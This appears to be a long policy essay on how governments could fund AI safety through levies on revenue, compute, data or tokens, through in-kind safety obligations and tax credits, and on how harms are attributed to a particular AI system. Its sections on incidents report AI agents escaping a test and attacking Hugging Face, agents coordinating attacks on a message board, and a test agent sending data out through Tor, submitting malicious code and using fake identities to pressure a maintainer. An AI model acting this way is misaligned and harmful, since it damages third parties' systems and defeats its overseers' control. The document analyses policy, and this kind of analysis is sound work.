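A flat price per byte of training data could overcharge developers of harmless models, because a hospital's collection of medical images can be enormous without making a model trained on it dangerous. The charge could instead be proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters in the model. If a language model with a trillion parameters and 50 terabytes of data owed $25 million, a medical model with a million parameters and 10 gigabytes of data would owe half a cent at the same rate.

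A charge on training data solves the problem of the hospital, but it is nearly the same as a compute charge, because the compute needed to train a standard language model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training data. Data is also harder to check than compute, since a cloud company can see how long its chips ran but may not know what its customer fed into them. A data charge makes more sense as compensation for the people who supplied the data. Of the three data taxes on Ramzanali's list, one targets surveillance data and another targets data brokers, which suggests that privacy is a larger concern than safety.

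### Would more expensive compute make AI safer?

Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else, so a charge on all compute makes their work more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when the overall effect on safety would still be good. Developers in the model race to build an advanced AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

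p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance. X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety. The exponents β and α set how quickly each improves with more compute, and A and B set how productive the developer is. The most important number is θ, which sets how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance improves.

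When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety, s, depends on X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ), so a cut in safety compute lowers s and a cut in performance compute raises it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price leads each developer to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, s rises by 41 percent, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster becomes 93 percent. If θ is 0.5, s falls by 16 percent and the chance drops to 88 percent.

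Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues mention a study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly with size, and treat it as a case where cheaper compute might be the safer policy. They checked their results numerically at many values instead of proving them, and the developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race. The model still undermines the assumption that a compute tax must improve safety because it slows everyone down.

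A discount for safety research would be hard to apply, because developers would have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research, and many experiments serve both purposes. At $100 million a year, the charge would probably change the price of compute too little to matter in either direction, so its main effect on safety would come from how the government spent the money.

### Tokens

A token tax charges for using a model instead of for training it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for one. Under their proposal, an AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Companies below a revenue threshold would pay nothing.

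The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. It would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model had generated its output. The first two steps still need research, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which is the most intrusive. They nevertheless rate token taxes as highly auditable in their comparison of robot taxes, which seems optimistic.

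Tokens are hard to count because they are not a standard unit. The number of tokens in a sentence can vary with the model and the language. A company would want to report more tokens to its customers than to the government. It could divide text into fewer tokens for the tax office, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute, partly because each computing operation produces more as technology improves. They expect a token tax to stay the same if a developer halves the computing operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, whereas a tax on operations would fall by half. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it will also fall if competition forces the developer to pass its savings on to customers. Only a fixed amount per token would avoid this, and it would make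 differences in how models count tokens much more important.

The House bill's choice between tokens and revenue is useful because the token rate could reach free services that a revenue tax would miss. Two percent of token value is more than 3 percent of revenue only when the tokens are worth over one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gave much of its service away. This would depend on how the Treasury valued free tokens.

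A more basic problem with using a token tax as a safety charge is that it charges the same for tokens used to write a birthday poem and tokens used to help with a cyberattack, and it misses tokens that nobody buys. When OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them itself, so a tax at the point of sale would probably have collected nothing. Irwin and colleagues present their tax as a way to address lost tax revenue, falling living standards, global inequality and the risk that governments stop depending on their citizens, not as a way to fund safety work. Its main advantage is that the customer's country collects the money, even if that country has no AI companies. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots, because the present tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines.

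### Users, and what Europe learned from charging for them

The European Union divides a supervisory fee among companies by number of users. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission recovers its supervision costs from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 of the act limits each company's fee to 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. The limit protects companies that are losing money, but Meta has complained that some companies with many users therefore pay nothing while others pay a disproportionate share.

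Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 and won. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The Digital Services Act required it to use a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The court did not reject charging by number of users. It kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly, so the companies did not get their money back immediately.

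Britain uses revenue for a similar purpose. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act from companies with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue. Companies are exempt if less than £10 million of that revenue comes from Britain. Only revenue connected with the regulated services qualifies, so C's phone sales would not increase its bill. This is fairer, but it leads to arguments over how to divide the income from products that mix regulated and unregulated services.

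The European case gives New York a reason to put the measure in a published rule before sending the first bill. It is also a reason for caution about charging by number of users. Even platforms with registered accounts can dispute who counts as a user, and AI developers' users are harder to count because many people use a developer's model through another company's app, and a single customer may run thousands of agents. The number of users is also only weakly related to the worst harms, since one capable attacker can do more damage than millions of people asking for recipes.

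### Will customers pay in the end?

Developers may pass the charge on to customers, and Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could stop people who can barely afford AI from using it. If A passed on the full charge, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 2 cents more at 0.1 percent of revenue and 60 cents more at the House bill's 3 percent.

The measure also affects whether companies pass the charge on to customers. A charge on revenue or tokens adds to the cost of every sale, which gives companies a reason to raise prices. A fixed bill of $25 million doesn't change with sales, so raising prices does not reduce it. D would have the most trouble passing on an equal share, because it would need to raise its prices by about 2.5 percent while competing with A, which would need to raise them by only 0.05 percent.

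A corrective tax should raise prices somewhat, so that the price customers see reflects the harm a product does to others. This justification for higher prices is weaker for New York's assessment or a flat research levy, where the increase is unrelated to how dangerous the product is.

### Will developers leave?

Developers might relocate to avoid a charge that depends on where they train models or keep their offices. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move to places with lower taxes. A charge on selling or operating a model is harder to avoid. Under New York's law, a developer that moves its head office to Texas still owes the charge if New Yorkers can use its model. It would have to withdraw from the state to escape the charge, which would make little sense when the amount at stake is a share of $10.4 million.

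Small state charges could still add up. If all 50 states set up offices with New York's reported budget, developers would pay $520 million a year, partly for officials in different states to read the same safety plans. A national charge would avoid this duplication, as would an agreement among states to share one assessor. Spangler quotes a White House official who says that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Whether a state may charge developers this way at all is a separate legal question.

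Other countries face a different threat, which is retaliation by the United States. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs in response. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure together, and they cite the EU's data protection law and AI Act as precedents. But both are regulations, so they do not show that a group could keep a tax in place under the threat of tariffs.

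### Open weights

D's published model is the hardest case for any charge on use. People who run their own copies buy no tokens and open no accounts, and D may not know how many of them there are. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their tax and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how people use the chips. That would be a lot of monitoring to collect a modest charge, though governments might want it for other reasons.

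A government could instead charge cloud companies that sell access to D's model, which would cover much of the commercial use but not private copies. Or it could charge D for training the model, before publication, while there is still only one company to bill. Being able to charge this early is the best argument for including compute in the measure. D could reply that it gives away a model that is useful to others, including safety researchers, and earns little money to pay the charge. Under New York's rules, a company with less than $500 million in revenue pays nothing, however widely its model spreads.

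A mixed measure would be a reasonable compromise. If half of the $100 million were divided in proportion to revenue and half in proportion to training compute, A would pay $45 million, B $25 million, C $19.5 million and D $10.5 million. D would pay about 1 percent of its revenue, ten times the rate under a pure revenue charge, but less than half what it would pay with equal shares. The half-and-half split is arbitrary, so it should be set in law or a published rule, where developers can contest it before they receive a bill.

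### Protecting the leaders from competition

Charges can help established companies by making it more expensive to catch up with them. A new charge on training would not apply to models that the leaders have already trained, but their challengers would have to pay it. Thresholds protect the smallest companies but create a problem for those just above them. Suppose a fifth developer, E, has $501 million in revenue and the government divides the bill equally among companies above $500 million. E owes $20 million, or 4 percent of its revenue, while a company with $499 million owes nothing. E could save money by turning away enough customers to fall below the threshold. The government can remove this jump by charging in proportion to revenue above $500 million. E would then pay about $1,000, and D about $510,000.

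A closer race is not always safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, when better performance makes safety much harder, cheaper compute for the more productive developer does less harm than the same discount for a rival, because a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to spend more on safety. When better performance makes safety only slightly harder, helping the weaker developer can be the better choice. Favoring the more cautious company can also backfire, since its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. The charges in this example are too small to change who leads the race, so D's limited ability to pay is a better reason to lower its bill than any prediction about how its rivals would respond.

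## Requiring safety work instead of money

D would struggle to find $20 million in cash, but it trains on as much compute as B and could let safety researchers use some of it. An in-kind obligation would let D contribute that compute instead, and the government would have no money to collect or spend. Taxing compute makes safety research more expensive along with everything else, and reserving a share of compute for safety avoids this. But it is much harder for the government to tell whether $50 million worth of safety work was useful, or whether the company would have done it anyway, than to confirm that a $50 million payment has arrived.

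### A share of research or compute

In October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, a group of researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. According to Insurance Journal, the group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Because they asked for a proportion, the amount would grow with the industry. If A spends $12 billion a year on research and development, a third is $4 billion, or 80 times its $50 million share of the levy.

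OpenAI had already made a smaller promise that summer, pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later and that both of its leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune the same, and said the problem got worse after the board's fight with chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

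Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledged amount would have shrunk as a share of the company's total compute. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent a year of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, that fixed amount would be about 0.6 percent of the total by the fourth year. A law would have to specify whether the required share applies to the current year's compute or to an earlier year's.

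### Staff, outside evaluators and audits

A government could instead require developers to employ safety staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. At the $350,000 per person assumed earlier for a testing agency, 100 people would cost $35 million a year, and senior AI researchers often cost far more. However, Anthropic was already paying these people, so its real contribution is the other work they have stopped doing.

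Headcount is a poor measure on its own. The superalignment team, for example, had staff but not enough compute. Team names are no better. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Either arrangement might satisfy a law that required only "a safety team". A more useful law would require named people with defined duties, including the authority to delay a release.

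Giving outside evaluators access costs a developer little money, but a levy can't secure that access, because an agency, however well funded, still can't examine a training run that a company keeps secret. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows the practices it describes, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

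Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI started a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four groups will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, and lists rules on secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In thezvi, Mowshowitz praises the commitments but says the companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. A legal duty would have to specify which meetings, code and records evaluators can see, because "employee-like" leaves that to the company.

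An audit is narrower because it checks what a developer did against a written standard. The developer usually pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. How much an audit improves safety also depends heavily on the standard. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. If the framework written for the law is the less demanding of the two, a company could pass every audit without becoming any safer.

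### Waiting

A developer can also contribute by delaying its own work. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready.

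Waiting gives testers more time, and the developer gives up some of its lead instead of money. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry by a median of only two to three days. In Gan's model, the large benefit came from a common rule that slowed all the companies.

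A wait also doesn't leave a developer's computers idle. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI measured fell by only about 2 percent.

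This means a government shouldn't treat a waiting period as if the developer had given up all the compute involved, though the restriction may still have served its purpose of containing one model. If A receives credit for waiting, the rule could require it to spend some of the freed compute on testing the model it is holding back.

### What developers must do now

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to review their public safety frameworks at least once a year and to send the state summaries, currently every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and adds independent audits of safety compliance, The Paypers reports. The annual audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier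 AI* (2026).

A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would go further by requiring annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. That is 9 percent of D's yearly revenue but less than 0.2 percent of A's. The bill would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would include start-ups that train a huge model before they have anything to sell, which the current law does not cover.

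Federal commitments are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline for minimum standards on internal controls is January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

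Legislation could make such duties binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier development. He suggests that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Companies can reverse voluntary measures whenever they like. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI said in September it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. No law required the halt or set conditions for ending it.

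None of these laws and proposals requires developers to spend a minimum amount on safety, so the one-third idea remains untested as a legal rule.

### How much of the work is new?

Suppose A spends $20 billion a year on compute and the government requires it to use 5 percent of that compute for safety. The required compute is worth $1 billion, 20 times A's $50 million share of the levy. But if A would have spent half of the $1 billion on safety anyway, the rule adds only $500 million. This is the problem of additionality, the extent to which a contribution pays for something that would not have happened without it.

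Even so, the rule looks far stronger than the levy. It would add as little as the $50 million levy only if A were already planning $950 million of the work. The levy itself might not increase total safety spending, because A could cut its internal safety budget by $50 million to pay it.

The rule is much harder on D. Suppose A spends half its compute bill, $10 billion, on training. D trains half as much, so at the same prices it spends $5 billion, most of it from investors. Five percent of that is $250 million, a quarter of D's revenue. D wouldn't have to pay that in cash if it had already paid for the compute, but it would lose five percent of its training capacity. The levy based half on revenue and half on compute would cost D $10.5 million.

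A flat minimum requires nothing more of a developer that already spends 6 percent on safety. Requiring every developer to add 2.5 percentage points would produce new work from all of them, but it would penalize those that started early. The flat minimum seems fairer, and it puts pressure on the developers doing the least.

### How to audit a spending rule

An auditor needs a definition of safety work, a baseline year for comparison, and records of how the company used its compute.

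Defining safety work is the hardest part, and a broad definition makes a spending rule easy to satisfy. ARI's proposed tax credit would cover eight kinds of research, including alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, bias and "effective human-AI interaction paradigms". A company could probably count designing a better chat window as the last of these.

Monitoring is a harder case because it does make AI safer. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If A monitored $6 billion of its computing at the same overhead, monitoring would cost $1.2 billion, and A would meet the 5 percent rule without doing any safety research. A government that wants research should set a separate minimum for it.

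The baseline year should end before the government announces the rule. Otherwise A could postpone safety work until it counts. The baseline should also be a share of compute instead of a dollar amount. Suppose A uses 2.5 percent of its compute for safety, and its compute bill grows from $20 billion to $30 billion. Its safety spending rises from $500 million to $750 million. Under a dollar baseline, the extra $250 million would count as added safety work, even though A's priorities and the share of compute it uses for safety haven't changed.

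Even with a good baseline, no one can tell what a company would have done without the rule. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training, tested its research systems for weaknesses and expanded its monitoring, although no spending rule was in place. If such a rule had taken effect that month, it would have been credited with these changes.

Records of compute use are the easiest part, since the leading developers already keep detailed ones. OpenAI must have tracked which models its chips were running to publish its figures on Astra. Its researchers must also apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The American Bazaar, which cites the Financial Times. If a researcher requested credits to make a model better at coding and the company later reported the same project as safety work, an auditor with both documents would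 notice the discrepancy.

However, an auditor can't tell from logs alone what counts as safety work. OpenAI used an existing classification of AI research to sort its coding agents' work into stages such as designing, building and running experiments. But an experiment that makes a model safer can go through the same stages as one that makes it more capable, so the auditor also needs to know each experiment's purpose. The records should also show the type of chip and the time of use. Otherwise, a developer could meet its quota with old chips that nobody else wanted.

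### Relabeling and work with two purposes

Relabeling means reporting ordinary work as safety work. Suppose A did $500 million of safety work in the baseline year and must now do $1 billion. It relabels $300 million of existing projects that fit the legal definition, such as fraud filters and reliability tests, and adds $200 million of new research. On paper, A has doubled its safety work, but the real increase is 40 percent.

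An auditor can catch much of this by applying the new definition to the old records. The fraud filters and reliability tests would then count in both years, which raises A's baseline to $800 million and leaves an increase of $200 million. The method won't detect projects that A had planned for this year anyway. It also works only if A has kept its old records, so the government should require record-keeping before it settles the definition.

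Developers can honestly describe some commercially useful work as safety work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to give harmful advice, and it also makes a better product. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to stop hackers from stealing its model weights, which protects the public from misuse of a stolen model and the company's technology from competitors. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. If all spending on such a system counted as safety work, a developer could meet its safety quota by speeding up the development of more powerful AI.

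One solution is to count only the extra cost of the safety work. If A would run a $100 million experiment for commercial reasons and its safety team adds $10 million of tests, only the $10 million should count. This will sometimes undercount useful research, but that seems better than counting the whole $100 million.

### Tax credits

Some proposals would reward developers for safety work instead of requiring it. ARI suggests a ten-year, 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve.

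It isn't clear whether the credit would apply to all of a company's qualifying spending or only to the increase. If A raised its spending from $500 million to $600 million, a credit on the whole amount would cost taxpayers $150 million, or $1.50 for each extra dollar of research. A credit on only the increase would cost $25 million, or 25 cents for each extra dollar.

The cheaper version has a different flaw. Because the baseline rises after a company spends more, a permanent increase is rewarded only once. A company that alternates between $500 million and $700 million would receive $50 million every second year, while one that spends $600 million every year would receive nothing. A fixed baseline, adjusted for the growth of the company's total research, would remove the reward for alternating.

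Tax credits are also worth little to loss-making companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which owe no federal corporate income tax, and ARI's proposal doesn't mention refunds. Companies that do benefit would pass part of the cost to the public. A quarter of A's $1 billion is $250 million, more than twice the entire $100 million safety budget.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose combining rewards with penalties. Their scheme, described in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, includes tax rewards for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, and rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply. The penalties would put pressure on developers that would ignore a credit, and the revenue would pay for public safety research. But that revenue would shrink as more companies complied, so the research would need another source of money. The customer credits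 would also require someone to certify which AI products are safe, which testers can't yet do reliably for the most capable models.

### Expertise inside companies and knowledge kept private

The best argument for requiring safety work instead of money is that only the developer can do some of that work. A developer's researchers can study a model while it is still training, months before outsiders see it, and can change the model when they find a problem. When OpenAI tightened its research systems in July and August 2026, most of the compute it allotted to Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. No university or government laboratory could have done that testing without access to OpenAI's systems.

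However, a company can keep what it learns to itself. If all four developers spend $25 million on the same problem and none of them publishes, they will have spent $100 million to learn what one of them could have learned for $25 million. A company will also tend to choose research that helps its own products, and it has little reason to look for evidence that its whole approach is unsafe.

ARI's publication rule would help reduce the duplication. Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model assist with a biological weapon, should not be public, but developers could share them with one another and with government testers. Companies will probably resist sharing anything that reveals how they train their models. Anthropic, for example, plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

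In-kind duties therefore make most sense for monitoring a developer's own models and giving outsiders access to them, while shared research and the defenses that hospitals or power companies run need money. A should monitor its models and provide access to them without any reduction in its cash bill, which it can easily afford. D has a better case for paying partly in compute, because anyone can already download its model and outside researchers mostly lack the computing power to study it. D could cover, say, $8 million of its $10.5 million bill with computing time for researchers chosen by the testing agency, on condition that they publish what they safely can. The agency should value that time at what it costs D to provide. If D charges customers $8 million for computing that costs it $3 million, a credit at the list price would reduce its bill by $5 million more than it spent.

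## Tracing a risk to a particular AI system

A government can bill developers A, B, C and D by revenue or compute without knowing whose model caused any harm. A charge based on risk requires attribution, which means assigning a harm, or a share of a risk, to a particular developer, model or project. Investigators could do this after two incidents in July 2026 because, in each case, the organization running the model had kept detailed records and published its findings, but an attacker has no reason to keep such records or publish findings.

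### From the chip to the user

Many parties contribute to a single AI product. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes D's published model (trains it further on a small set of examples) until it stops refusing to write attack software. Another company builds the altered model into a coding agent and rents chips from a cloud provider to run it. If a customer then uses the agent to break into a hospital's records, each party will have left some evidence.

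| Party | What it supplied | Evidence that could tie it to the break-in | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors | Sales records | Nearly everything, since the same chips also run harmless programs |
| Cloud provider | Computing time | Bills and network traffic | What the rented chips were doing |
| Developer (D) | The original model | Tests of whether that model can plan such an attack | Whether it would have agreed to before the fine-tuning |
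| Fine-tuner | Training that removed the refusals | The training examples, and tests before and after | Who went on to use the altered model |
| Deployer | The agent and its tools | Logs of requests and actions | Whether the customer could have used another product |
| User | The instruction to attack | Account, payment and message records | Whether the user would have succeeded without AI |

The evidence is generally better closer to the user, who is often the party least able to pay. Testing a model before and after fine-tuning also helps. If D's original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the start-up's fine-tuned version refuses only 5, the start-up clearly made the model more dangerous, though D could have foreseen that someone would do so.

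*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in practice, companies such as Microsoft and Google fill several of these roles at once, and that fine-tuning makes it harder to tell users from producers. Some have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything a system depends on, but there is no standard way to write one.

A tax avoids some of these difficulties because the taxpayer doesn't have to be the party that caused the harm. Faivre and Cen would decide whether to tax developers, deployers or data center owners by asking who should bear the cost, which tax is practical to collect, and whether it would give the right incentives. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers and defines them by the compute they use for training, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. A start-up that adds a little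 training to D's model probably doesn't qualify, so D may be the only company in this chain with duties under the act.

### Two incidents with a known source

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. When they checked the agent's activity, they found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

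The staff then searched the records of all 122 test runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent).

Those percentages are a weaker basis for a risk-based charge than they seem. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The records show which model acted, but not how much of the risk came from the model and how much from the test.

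OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

The records that linked the attack on Hugging Face to a particular AI system were held by OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 and that OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents the next day. OpenAI publicly named its models as the source on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company realized its agent was responsible only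 after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, Reuters, 2026).

Hugging Face might never have found the source alone. The agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services and relayed traffic through one of those accounts. Anyone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face could easily have reached an innocent customer of another company first. Once OpenAI had named itself, the authorities knew whom to question, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

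### Harms with many sources

Researchers and companies recorded far more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that AI speeds up both the discovery of flaws and their use in attacks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides a cyberattack into seven steps, looks at how AI changes each, and then does the same for defense.

Suppose developer A's model finds a flaw in hospital software, and the software's maintainers publish a repair. An attacker asks developer C's model to compare the old and new versions, learns where the flaw was, and attacks hospitals that have not yet installed the repair. A's model protected the hospitals that updated quickly but indirectly exposed the others, and C's model sped up the attack. A hospital can recover the attack code, but the code may not identify the model that helped write it.

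Harm can also come from many agents acting together. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Forlini reports that they found 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious upload, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

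All 700 agents belonged to OpenAI, so one company was clearly the source. If 400 had run on company A's model, 200 on company B's and 100 on company C's, dividing responsibility by number of agents would attribute 57 percent of the attack to A, even if one of C's agents had found the way in. Testing each model on its own might not have revealed a problem.

### Why it is hard to name a cause

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives a strange result when several models could each have given an attacker the same help, because the developer whose model the attacker used does not count as a cause, whichever developer that is. Suppose an attacker gets instructions from A's model that B's and C's models would also have given. Without A's model, the attacker would have used B's and the harm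 would still have happened, so A is not a cause under the test.

When a harm depends on several parties, each of them is responsible under the test. The attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's models, its decision to test them without the usual safeguards, an unknown flaw in another company's software, and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. That particular attack would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. If the loss were $12 million and each of the three companies were responsible for all of it, together they would owe $36 million. Formulas can divide such a loss, but only after investigators have identified everyone who contributed.

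Private copies of open-weight models are hard to charge for, and they also leave no usage records for investigators. Hugging Face benefited from this privacy during its own investigation. The hosted models it tried first blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, and none of the attacker's data left its systems. An attacker who runs D's model privately has the same privacy.

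The worst harms have not happened yet, so a regulator can attribute only a probability of harm to a particular AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Analysts first use historical rates, past cases and expert reviews to estimate how likely each part of a scenario is without language models. They then estimate how much risk the models add. This is harder for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios could not happen without AI and so have no baseline for comparison.

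Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The model adds $100 million a year in expected harm. If the attack happens, the chance that the model made the difference is one in three (assuming that it never prevents an attack). More generally, if the model multiplies the risk by R, that chance is

(R − 1) / R

A civil court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the disaster would award nothing unless R, the risk with the model divided by the risk without it, was above 2. A developer whose model raised the risk by half would therefore pay nothing after the disaster. A charge collected in advance doesn't have this cutoff, which is a strong reason to use one for rare disasters, but it requires an estimate of R.

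### Measuring what a model adds

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline, such as people using only a search engine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on this difference. Researchers usually measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model. They call the difference in performance "uplift", a term defined in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Assigning people to the two groups at random makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled to begin with.

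*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

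Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

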